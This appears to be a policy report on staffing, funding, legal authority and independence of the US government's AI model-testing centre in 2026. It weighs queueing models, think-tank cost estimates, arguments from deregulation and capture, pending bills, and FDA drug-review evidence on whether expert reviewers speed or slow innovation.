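Cutting capacity from 12 reviews a year to 10, a loss of one-sixth, triples the average wait from four months to twelve. Models arrive at irregular intervals, so the team needs spare capacity to clear the backlog when several come at once, and the cut removes two-thirds of that spare capacity. The average wait would also rise to twelve months if capacity stayed at 12 but the number of models grew to 11 a year.

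A real agency would cope better than this because it could agree on dates with companies in advance, shorten the reviews of less risky models, or borrow staff. But a modest cut can still make an already busy review body very slow.

Without the gate, companies release their models when they are ready. If any model that arrives while the testers are busy goes out untested, the share of models the government doesn't test is λ/(λ + μ). The same cut raises this share from 43% to 47%, or from about 3.9 models a year to 4.3, without delaying any release. The average loss of safety is fairly small in this example, and the testers could reduce it by giving priority to the riskiest models, but a single missed model could still be the dangerous one.

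Cutting oversight capacity therefore harms innovation where regulators must approve products before release, and harms safety where they don't. Regulators of medicines and medical devices have this approval role, so studies of them are the natural place to look for evidence of delay.

American companies mostly do not face such a gate. The executive order of June 2026 makes early government access voluntary and limits it to 30 days, so a shortage of testers should not delay a release for long. Losing testers in the United States would therefore mainly threaten safety, which is not the concern raised by critics who talk about competition with China.

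The government improvised restrictions on model releases in 2026, blocking Mythos and Fable and delaying OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These decisions hurt the companies, but Transformer attributes them to arguments among senior officials and gives no sign of a backlog at the centre. Better-informed officials might have decided faster, though these cases can't establish that.

OpenAI's proposals would put the United States somewhere between the two systems. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, OpenAI's chief executive asked lawmakers in June for more money and scientists for government testing, but opposed requiring federal approval before a release. OpenAI's blueprint would make evaluation compulsory for the most capable models once the centre had enough capacity. The centre could recommend changes but not block a model. If it missed a legal deadline because it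 lacked staff or hardware, the company could release the model without penalty. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules that included "pre-deployment evaluation gates".

With a deadline like the one in the June blueprint, an understaffed centre could delay a model only until the time limit, after which the model would be released without a completed government test. This protects companies from the twelve-month wait in the example, but a shortage of government staff would also weaken the safety check without anyone having to repeal it.

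### What adequate capacity would cost

The three think tanks have each estimated what the centre would need. All of their figures are well above its $10 million yearly appropriation.

| Estimate | Cost per year | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, limited centre | $26 million | Basic evaluations and standards; many secondary tasks dropped |
| Institute for Progress, fully equipped centre | $84 million | All of the AI Action Plan's relevant tasks; about $350,000 per employee |
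| Egan and colleagues | $59.2 million | 100 staff at about $342,000 each; $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel; $5 million for computing |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | 80 to 150 technical staff; a highly secure computing facility |

The Institute for Progress sorted the jobs the administration had already given the centre into four groups and estimated how many people each would need. It checked its figures with members of evaluation organisations and against staffing at bodies such as UK AISI. It assumed a salary of $195,200 per employee, near the top of the federal scale, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs. For a fully equipped centre, the four groups would cost $52 million, enough for roughly 150 people if it all went on staff. The institute then added managers, support staff and overheads,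 followed by a further 10% for outside contracts and 8% for computing power.

Computing is the least certain part. The 8% allowance is about $6 million a year, close to the $5 million that Egan and colleagues assume. The Federation of American Scientists wants a far more ambitious facility, cut off from outside networks and able to withstand attacks by foreign governments. It argues that some tests require the government to host a copy of the model, which a foreign state might try to steal. The cluster could be small, perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, but the security would be expensive and probably explains much of the set-up cost. A centre that tested models on the companies' own computers would not need this security, but it could not run those tests.

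All of these estimates come from organisations that want a larger centre, and the estimates cover the cost of activities rather than the value of results. The Institute for Progress calls $84 million "an exceptional return on investment" and compares it to the price of one F-35 fighter jet. The comparison shows that the government could afford the centre, but it doesn't include a figure for the harm the money would prevent. The institute also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its budget to the centre as Britain does to UK AISI. This is a poor guide to how much the centre needs, because testing a model does not cost more in a larger country.

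The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, close to the estimate for a limited centre, although officials prepared the request before the release of Mythos. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the House bill that would provide $20 million, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million a year. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, telling colleagues that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need, according to FedScoop. Transformer's sources said instead that he withdrew it because House rules capped the amount in the bill at $20 million.

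## The case that smaller oversight bodies do not hold a country back

The United States leads the world in AI with a testing centre far smaller than the three think tanks recommend. People who favour few rules and a small role for government see no reason why the centre's size should make the country lose that lead. Some also expect a larger centre to do harm, because it would result in more rules, which established companies would turn to their own advantage.

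### What the position's holders have said

Vice President JD Vance gave the best-known statement of this view at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he called American leadership in AI "no accident" and credited an open regulatory environment that encouraged companies to experiment and invest. He said the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

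Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made a similar argument when he renamed the testing centre that June. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". He also promised that commercial AI would remain secure by national security standards. Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory". It makes more sense if Lutnick meant that the government would test models without forcing companies to act on the results.

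The administration set out its full strategy in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which describes AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies).

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defends the same approach in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. It praises Vance for favouring "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should normally be free to try a new technology without asking officials first. It blames Europe's weak technology industry on layers of restrictive digital rules, the latest being the EU's AI Act.

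Nearly all of these complaints are about how strict the rules are. Vance's European examples were the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and the Digital Services Act, which covers online content. Neither has much to do with how many AI experts a government employs. None of these people argued that a country does better when its officials know less about AI.

The administration planned for officials to learn more about AI. The Action Plan includes more than a dozen recommendations that involve the centre, including testing American and foreign models and helping intelligence agencies follow AI projects abroad. The plan also urges federal agencies, including the centre, to prioritise recruiting leading AI researchers. The recommendations are not legally binding, but the administration later asked Congress for money to carry them out. According to the Institute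 for Progress, the $27 million request for fiscal 2027 consisted of an $11 million base and a $16 million expansion for faster testing of frontier models, work on Chinese models and assessments of AI progress.

Other conservatives have accepted the need for some expertise. In a briefing for a January 2026 hearing, the Republican-led House Science Committee (2026) described the centre as a hub for AI technical expertise. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a favourable commentary in the Daily Signal, quotes Vance conceding that not "all concerns about safety go out the window".

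Few people who hold this position want a government with no capacity to test AI. The disagreement is over whether a small centre that relies on voluntary cooperation is enough.

### The argument from American leadership

The most direct argument is that the United States leads in AI with a tiny government testing body. If that is true, a country does not need a large one to lead.

The second premise is easy to support. The centre's $10 million appropriation for 2025 was about $1 for every $28,600 of private AI investment in the United States that year, based on the investment figure in *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index. Even the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress recommends would be only about $1 for every $3,400.

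American leadership is clear on some measures and narrow on others:

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 |
| Private AI investment in 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Data centres | 5,427 | Fewer than 543 |
| Performance of the best model, March 2026 | 2.7% ahead | 2.7% behind |

The counts of models and data centres come from Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). It uses the 12 February 2026 version of a list of notable models that Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiles by hand. Epoch AI keeps adding to it, which probably explains why *Who Can Change Course?* gives a higher figure of 59 for the United States. The American lead is clear with either figure.

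The investment figures exaggerate that lead because they leave out much of China's spending, which the government channels to companies through state funds (Quartz, 2026). The performance gap figure comes from Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), which also reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek briefly matched the best American model in February 2025. The United States was still ahead in mid-2026 by an estimated three to eight months, a smaller lead than its spending might suggest.

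Even a large US lead would not show that oversight capacity is unimportant, because the country has other advantages that could easily keep it ahead despite any damage from having a weak testing body. Its companies have far more private capital than their rivals. It has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, and more than ten times as many data centres. The American company Nvidia also supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing power.

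The United States was producing the most notable models long before it had a testing body, so the size of that body cannot have created the lead.

Comparing countries doesn't solve the problem. Britain's institute is much larger than the American centre, and the AI Index lists only one notable British model for 2025, but that doesn't show that Britain would have built more models with fewer testers. Europe as a whole released two, and R Street would blame European rules for that. But the EU has both strict rules and too few AI specialists in its AI Office, so its poor record cannot show that expert testers hold an industry back.

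The American lead is also weak evidence about safety. *Who Can Change Course?* argues that a list of national assets does not show who can revise a decision when the technology or the evidence changes. A country could release the most models and still be slow to notice that one of them was dangerous.

American leadership is much better evidence against the strong claim that low oversight capacity soon makes a country lose its lead than against the weaker claim that it slows progress. The centre has been small throughout the three years since its announcement. If this had slowed American AI progress by 5%, for example, the country would have lost about eight weeks over that time, too little to detect in the table's figures. A 25% slowdown would have set it back about nine months. That is more than its whole current lead, so without the slowdown the United States would be a year or more ahead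 of China. This is possible, but nothing in the evidence suggests an effect that large.

DeepSeek matched the best American model in the same month that the administration was reported to be planning layoffs at NIST, too early for those plans to have contributed to the Chinese progress that supporters of a bigger centre might cite. The United States has also become less attractive to foreign talent. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in the last year alone. The decline began years before the testing centre existed. If the United States loses its lead, this could be a more important cause than a shortage of government testers.

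The administration also predicts that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards, in the plan's introduction, which CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces with comments. If so, influence comes from market share, and a country does not need many experts on standards committees. American companies' acceptance of the EU's code of practice fits this view. But Lutnick also told the centre to help ensure American dominance of international standards, so he evidently did not expect market share alone to achieve this.

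### Companies know more and have reasons to be careful

Another argument is that companies know more about frontier models than governments do. Of the 95 notable models that Epoch AI counted for 2025, industry alone produced 87 and universities alone produced one. If companies also have good reasons to avoid harm, a government team may add little to what they would do anyway.

AI companies have their own reasons to make their models safe, because a dangerous model can drive away customers, bring lawsuits and provoke new laws. In September 2026, the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a voluntary agreement, with no stated penalties, to control their models' behaviour and bring in outside auditors. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said the agreement's purpose was to assure the public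 that the technology was trustworthy.

The weakness of the argument is that a company normally pays for only part of the harm it causes. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $2 billion accident by one percentage point. It prevents $20 million of harm on average, so society gains. But if the company would pay for only 30% of the damage, the precaution saves it just $6 million on average, and a company that cares only about its own costs would skip it.

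This does not necessarily mean that the government needs more testers. A supporter of light regulation could propose making companies pay for all the harm they cause, which would make the precaution worth buying. This would work less well for the worst accidents, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Courts would also need people who could work out whether a model had caused the harm.

Companies' superior knowledge has limits too. The Action Plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given answer, and it treats this as an obstacle to using AI in defence. Companies also share less with outsiders than they used to. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as training dataset size for several of their largest models. A wider knowledge gap between companies and outsiders strengthens the case for leaving decisions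 to the companies, but it also makes it harder for anyone else to tell whether the companies are deciding well.

### Larger agencies may ask for more rules

Some economists doubt that a testing body would remain a testing body if it grew. Shughart (2021) argues that officials, like anyone else, want promotions and better pay, and that many want to manage more people and larger budgets. Applied to AI, the argument would run as follows:

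1. Testers' careers benefit when their agency becomes more important.
2. An agency that finds dangers becomes more important.
3. A larger agency will therefore look for more dangers and recommend more action against them.
4. Politicians will turn some of those recommendations into rules.

The last step has some support. The law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* notes that the centre's evaluations could prompt other agencies to issue regulations. The Action Plan also suggests that regulators explore, over time, using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI.

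The third step is more doubtful, because careful testing can also reduce alarm. British and American testers weakened the case for an emergency response to Kimi K3 when they found that it trailed the leading American models in cyber capability. An agency could still exaggerate its findings, but other experts could challenge them if it published them.

The centre's history so far gives the argument little support. It gained no regulatory powers in its first three years, and Lutnick and the White House gave it its additional tasks. This is weak evidence against the argument, since the centre never became large. But keeping it small did not prevent senior officials from restricting Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2026, so politicians can restrict AI without a large agency recommending it.

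### Rules may favour established companies

Vance told the Paris summit that the people who most wanted AI regulation were often those who already had an advantage in the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. He gave the GDPR as an example, saying that small firms must pay continuing compliance costs or risk huge fines, and that some block users in the EU instead.

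Many compliance costs, such as hiring lawyers and writing reports, do not depend much on a company's size. A rule that costs every company $2 million a year would take 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million, but only 0.01% for a company that earns $20 billion.

Early rules are also risky because officials tend to write them around existing products. For example, a rule requiring developers to monitor all their users might suit companies that run their models on their own computers, but a company that lets people download its model could not comply. The Action Plan supports such open-weight models partly because start-ups can adapt them without depending on a large supplier.

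OpenAI asked for both a stronger testing centre and relief from state laws, which fits Vance's suspicion fairly well, but a rule can help an established company and still protect the public.

The argument is much weaker against a testing body than against rules. Voluntary tests impose no compliance costs on a start-up that declines them, and a public body can lower costs by giving away its methods and software, as Britain's institute does. A regulator with its own testers may even be fairer to newcomers, because it can judge a start-up's product directly. Officials who cannot test a product have to rely on what its maker tells them, and they will probably trust a company with a long record more than a start-up with no other products.

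Yet voluntary testing could favour large companies in another way. The centre has signed agreements with some of the biggest developers, whose models matter most to national security. Those companies may get free expert testing, early warning of flaws and regular contact with officials, while a smaller competitor gets none of this. A very small centre would probably widen this gap, because it would have time for only a few companies.

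### Officials can make mistakes or serve the industry

Giving officials power over an industry also gives the industry a reason to influence them. The economist George Stigler, whose theory Shughart draws on, described the state as a potential resource or threat to every industry. The state can forbid a product, subsidise it or burden its competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee.

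Capture is an obvious risk in AI testing. A few companies release many of the leading models, and OpenAI alone accounted for 19 of the 95 on Epoch AI's list for 2025. The centre needs these companies' permission to test new models, its staff could earn more by working for them, and some of its leaders came from them. A tester who hopes to work at a company next year has a reason to avoid offending it, though none of this shows that anyone has softened a finding.

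Honest officials can also be wrong. They may escape criticism for blocking a harmless model, even though the company and its customers lose out, because few people will ever learn what the model could have done. But if they approve a dangerous model, everybody will know whom to blame. So even very able officials are likely to be too cautious.

This is a good argument against giving officials the power to block models, but a poor one for having fewer experts. Ministers and presidents can intervene with or without expert advice, and they are probably more likely to make mistakes without it.

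The fear of capture is also hard to reconcile with the fear that agencies always want more rules, since an agency that served the industry would presumably regulate it lightly. Both fears can be justified at once only if the agency writes rules that suit the largest companies and burden their competitors. Vance warned about this outcome, but the American centre cannot bring it about because it has no power to write rules.

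A smaller staff may even make capture easier, because officials who can't check a company's claims have to take its word. Lawmakers already hear a lot from the industry. Stanford HAI counted 102 witnesses at legislative hearings on AI in 2025, up from five in 2017, and the industry's share rose from 13% to 37%. If the government cut its own testers, companies would still want to persuade lawmakers, but fewer people could tell those lawmakers when a company was wrong.

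## The case that legal power and independence matter more than size

The arguments for and against a bigger testing centre both focus on size. A third position is that a skilled body achieves little if nobody has to listen to it or if officials can suppress its findings. If so, headcount and budget are poor measures of what a country loses when it weakens its oversight.

Transformer made this case about the US centre in the summer of 2026. It argued that the centre had been sidelined rather than threatened, because no federal agency or AI company has a legal duty to listen to it. Transformer listed money, authority and influence among the things the centre lacks, but doubted that even a budget as large as its British counterpart's would give it enough authority to do its job.

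The argument has three steps:

1. Experts test a model and produce findings.
2. The findings matter only if they reach somebody who can act on them, such as a minister, a company or a customer.
3. Findings reliably influence those people only if the testers have legal power, standing in government or the freedom to publish.

A made-up example shows why legal power and independence could matter more than size. Suppose a testing body finds 60% of the serious dangers in new models, and the people in charge act on 10% of its findings. They then deal with 6% of the dangers. Hiring more testers might raise the share found to 80%, but the people in charge would still deal with only 8%. If they instead acted on half of the original findings, they would deal with 30%.

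However, this result depends on how many of the findings are already acted on. At 90%, the extra testers would raise the share of problems dealt with from 54% to 72%, while full compliance would raise it only to 60%. The third position therefore applies to oversight bodies whose findings are mostly ignored.

### Whether findings reach the people who decide

The US centre looks like such a body, mainly because its tests seem to have had little effect on the Commerce Department's export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. Transformer cites a Politico report that named seven officials in the early discussions, none from the centre. The centre's director at the time, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday.

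Other officials had better access than Fall. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that when Amazon had concerns about safety at Anthropic, its point of contact was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. While Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed access to advanced models at the G7 summit, Fall was in meetings in Washington.

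Belonging to the department that had the legal power to block the models was evidently not enough for the centre. But influence is hard to observe from outside. Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, and he may have passed on advice that no journalist heard about. Transformer also noted reports that the centre would play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards the White House was preparing.

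The first step, that the centre's experts produce useful findings, is also in some doubt. The documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US centre. The centre may have reported its findings privately. If it did find less, its size is an obvious explanation, since UK AISI has a much larger staff and almost six times the funding.

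### Legal power, standing and publicity

Neither body has direct regulatory powers, so legal power cannot explain why UK AISI seems to have more influence. Transformer points to the institute's standing in government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to British regulators' work.

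UK AISI is both larger and better connected than the US centre, so comparing them cannot show which advantage matters more. Cases where a body's size stayed the same are more useful. UK AISI's 17 days without new American models show that a large staff is not enough, but they don't show that a small staff would be enough.

Standing is also easy to lose. It depends on particular people and on a prime minister who wants their advice, and the next prime minister could ignore them without changing any law. It may conflict with independence, because an adviser who needs a leader's attention has a reason to avoid giving unwelcome news. Nothing suggests this has happened in Britain, but UK AISI's influence comes partly from the same kind of closeness to political leaders that worries critics of the US centre's new arrangements.

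Publicizing test results does not require a leader's attention. The Associated Press story on ABC News compares AI testing with American car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the results so that buyers can choose a safer car. The comparison only partly supports relying on publicity, because the agency that runs the crash tests also sets national safety standards.

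Publishing flaws in AI models works best when readers can protect themselves. A business that reads about security flaws in a Chinese model can choose another one. The business can do much less about a criminal who uses a powerful model to attack it, and may need someone with the legal power to intervene.

The US centre now has fewer ways to exert influence. Its official mission is to lead unclassified evaluations, but the executive order of June 2026 put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of classified cyber testing. Those agencies also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Other agencies now produce the official measurements in cybersecurity, the area that worries the White House most, though the centre can still test the same models.

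### The dispute over White House control

The informal reporting line to the White House would give the centre more standing but might make it less independent. Critics fear that its findings could be altered or toned down. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" who would serve the public.

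Political pressure could also lead to exaggerated findings. The administration has been hostile to Anthropic and friendlier to some of its competitors, so it could have reasons to play up one company's risks and play down another's. There is no public evidence that it has changed a finding in either direction.

People who see an advantage in the arrangement expect more prominence and perhaps more money. Decisions about AI increasingly happen at the top of the government. For example, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which includes Bessent and Vice President JD Vance (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Such a group could easily overlook a testing centre several levels down in the Commerce Department.

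Senator Ted Budd's position is somewhere in between. In his letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he asked for the centre to resume publishing, called the NSA's cybersecurity expertise "critical" and wanted the two bodies to work together.

Budd's combination would make political control less worrying. If the centre published its methods and results, other testers could try to reproduce them, and a softened conclusion would be easier to spot. Most assessments are now unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether the White House has changed anything. They would find it even harder to notice if officials steered the centre away from testing a particular model. An informal arrangement may also leave no record of who asked for what.

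### What the codification bill would change

The main proposal for giving the centre a firmer position is the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte. It would establish the centre in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill went from introduction to committee approval in one week in June 2026, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0.

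The table compares the centre's problems with the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version the committee adopted with a few additions.

| Problem in 2026 | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Nobody has to act on the findings | Give the director no regulatory or enforcement power |
| Senior officials decide without the centre | Include the director in any White House interagency process on AI policy, with the right to send advice directly to the National Security Council |
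| Officials halted most published assessments | Let the director publish assessments, without requiring it |
| The White House removed a director after four days | Set no fixed term and no protection from dismissal |
| Companies can refuse access | Keep testing agreements voluntary |
| The yearly appropriation is $10 million | Authorise $20 million a year |

The seat in White House discussions is probably the most useful change for anyone who holds the third position. It would give the director a place in those discussions by law while keeping the centre inside NIST, whose review procedures would apply to the centre's publications. But a president who disliked the director's advice could still have the director replaced.

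One clause would bar federal, state and local governments from using information that a company gave the centre to regulate that company's related activities. The centre would also need the company's consent to publish that information. These protections should make companies more willing to cooperate, especially those whose lawyers worry about liability. But they could leave the centre freer to publish on Chinese open-weight models, which it can download without the developer's help, than on unreleased American ones.

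The bill would offer job applicants more stability, but only for five years, after which the law would expire. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the centre could do what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

Obernolte himself called $20 million a year "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee added to those responsibilities by amending the bill to include work on standards for AI agents, on explaining how models reach their answers, and on AI systems that do AI research. Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment and another that would have removed a limit of 15 on the number of technical experts the centre could hire under special pay rules, which allow salaries up to the vice president's.

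The higher figure had support from both parties. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said he favoured more than $20 million but did not want to endanger the bill. Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment, according to FedScoop. These figures only authorise spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

### Proposals to move the centre

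Some lawmakers want to take the centre out of NIST. The bill would allow, but not require, the commerce secretary to study whether the centre should join another part of the department or become a separate agency within it. A broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would directly move the centre out of NIST but keep it within Commerce. The centre would also license the private auditors of AI companies.

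According to Transformer's sources, some lawmakers have considered departments other than Commerce, because its main mission is economic growth, which could conflict with safety. The Department of Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The State Department has expertise in diplomacy, and the Department of War (the Pentagon) in military uses of AI.

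Each move would replace one conflict of interest with another. The Pentagon wants to use the models it would be testing, and has already fought with Anthropic over the terms. Departments that handle many secrets would probably publish less. The centre played only a small part in the Anthropic decision, which suggests that the choice of department matters less than whether its leaders have to consult the testers.

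The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded laboratory, sponsored by the Commerce Department, instead of relocating the centre. This would add flexibility and technical depth, but the laboratory would need access to decision-makers as much as the centre does.

### The proposals after the November 2026 elections

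None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Transformer reported that the Great American AI Act had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, mainly because most Democrats thought it would override too many state AI laws. Its sponsors then tried to pass parts of it separately.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill, introduced in July, as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would give the commerce secretary the legal power to suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50's summary.

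H.R. 9363 does not seem to have advanced since June. In September, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). That month, Ted Cruz, whose spokesperson had once criticised the centre's predecessor as alarmist, was negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill in the Senate (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). A month after the elections, Arnold and Amdur (2026) were still urging Congress to take decisive action in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*.

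Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when a new Congress takes over in January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them. The unanimous committee vote suggests that codification could succeed on a second attempt, though lawmakers have not yet agreed on funding.

### Power without expertise

One objection to the third position is that legal power can do harm when the people who hold it don't understand the technology. Suppose two of 100 new models are dangerous, and a body with poor testers flags one of them along with ten harmless ones. Officials can check these warnings before acting if the body only has the power to advise. But if the body has the power to block models and blocks every model it flags, it stops ten harmless models along with the dangerous one, and still misses the second dangerous model.

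The Anthropic export controls illustrate part of this problem. In a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked the Commerce Department how it distinguished between advanced models and how it evaluated them. They wrote that other developers needed to know whether their systems might face similar restrictions. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the administration's approach was creating uncertainty for the industry and national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026).

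The government did have experts in this case, so using them better might have helped more than hiring others. But the FRONTIER Act would give its emergency power to the commerce secretary, who would need someone able to tell an imminent catastrophe from a false alarm. The EU's AI Office already has enforcement powers but too few specialists to use them fully.

An oversight body therefore seems to need both expertise and authority. The third position is a persuasive objection to measuring capacity by headcount, but a much weaker reason to stop worrying about headcount. Dismissing testers whom everyone ignores might do little harm at first, but that could change suddenly. Bullock expects that a frightening incident could quickly create interest in strengthening the centre. A president could order officials to consult its experts the same day, but replacing experts who had left could take more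 than a year.

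## Whether expert regulators speed up or slow down innovation

The best-measured evidence on whether expert officials speed up innovation comes from drug regulation. No company can sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The agency records the dates of each application and approval, so researchers can compare waiting times with the number of staff it had.

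### What extra drug reviewers achieved

Before 1992, drug approvals lagged because the FDA had too few staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Riskier Drugs Tied to Faster U.S. Approval, Industry Financing* (2008). That year Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the agency charge companies for reviewing their drugs. In return, the FDA accepted deadlines for most of its reviews. The fee for an application with clinical data rose from an initial $100,000 to $573,500 by 2004.

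Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) compared approval times for 843 applications, submitted between 1977 and 2000, with FDA staffing and company characteristics. Reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff, and the amount of funding for staff mattered much more than its source. The average approval would still have taken about 24 months if the FDA had kept its 1980 staffing, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003). Carpenter said the benefit of extra staff was visible several years before the fee law, PDUFA, and that his team found no other clear effect of the law.

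This is the most direct evidence that more reviewers mean faster innovation. But it is a correlation over 23 years in which other things also changed, such as patient groups campaigning for faster approval of AIDS drugs. The study also mostly measures the benefit of hiring. Dismissing 100 reviewers could add more than 3.3 months if the most experienced ones left, or less if managers chose carefully whom to dismiss.

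Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, studied the law's effect on approval times using 662 FDA-approved drugs. Approval times were already falling by about 1.7% a year, so simply comparing the years before and after 1992 would have overstated the law's effect. They estimated how far times would have fallen without the law, allowing for the type of drug and whether the FDA had given it priority.

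| Estimated average approval time | 1991 | 1997 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the fee law | 24.2 months | 14.9 months | 14.2 months |
| Without the fee law | 24.2 months | 22.3 months | 20.4 months |

By 2002 the law was saving 6.2 months per drug, about 62% of the total fall. Most of the gain came in the first five years, perhaps because the agency made the easiest improvements first.

The law brought money and deadlines at the same time, so this study cannot separate their effects. Carpenter's result suggests that the added staff accounted for most of the time saved, and the two estimates are fairly consistent. At 3.3 months per 100 people, saving 6.2 months would take about 190 extra staff. The fees, which raised $149 million in 2002, could easily have paid for them.

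Faster reviews shortened only part of a drug's path to patients. Companies usually spend two to four times as long on clinical development as the FDA does on its review, and Berndt and colleagues found no appreciable effect on that earlier stage. The FDA could also meet a deadline by sending the company a list of problems to fix. Between 1997 and 2002, it generally met its review deadlines but approved only 20% of standard drugs within 12 months.

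The same researchers checked whether FDA approvals slowed down when the agency had no confirmed commissioner. One version of the analysis showed no significant effect, while another implied that approvals took 48% longer, which the researchers found implausible. Officials and people in the industry doubted that a commissioner made much difference to routine reviews. This is mildly reassuring about the US AI testing centre, which has had no permanent director since July 2026. But the FDA has thousands of staff and settled procedures, while the centre has a few dozen people and probably depends more on its director.

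### Whether faster approval made drugs less safe

A faster review is worth less if the reviewer misses a danger. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied this risk in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, they examined 313 drugs that the FDA had approved since 1993, when it was aiming to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline.

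The researchers compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Companies later withdrew the pre-deadline drugs from the market 5.5 times as often, according to Insurance Journal, and those drugs were 4.4 times as likely to receive the FDA's most serious safety warning.

One explanation is that reviewers rushed to finish. Another is that the drugs that took until the deadline were the hardest to judge, and would have caused more safety problems whenever the FDA approved them. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate depends on a small number of drugs. FDA officials also disputed the study's data in a letter to the journal later that year, so the multiples are best treated as rough. If rushing was the cause, the problem was a deadline that left reviewers too little time, and more reviewers would have eased it.

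Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2005), in *Industry funding of the FDA*, looked at all approvals together and found no statistically significant difference in the share of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons before and after the law. The two findings are compatible, because the extra staff may have made most reviews faster without making them worse, while the deadlines may have caused a few bad decisions.

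Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, developed a way to weigh faster reviews against lost safety. In a later summary, Philipson and Sun valued the faster reviews at $18–31 billion and the lost safety at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion. The upper limit looks cautious because it includes every drug that companies submitted under the law and later withdrew for safety reasons, even if a slower review would not have stopped it. Together, these drugs caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life, according to NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*.

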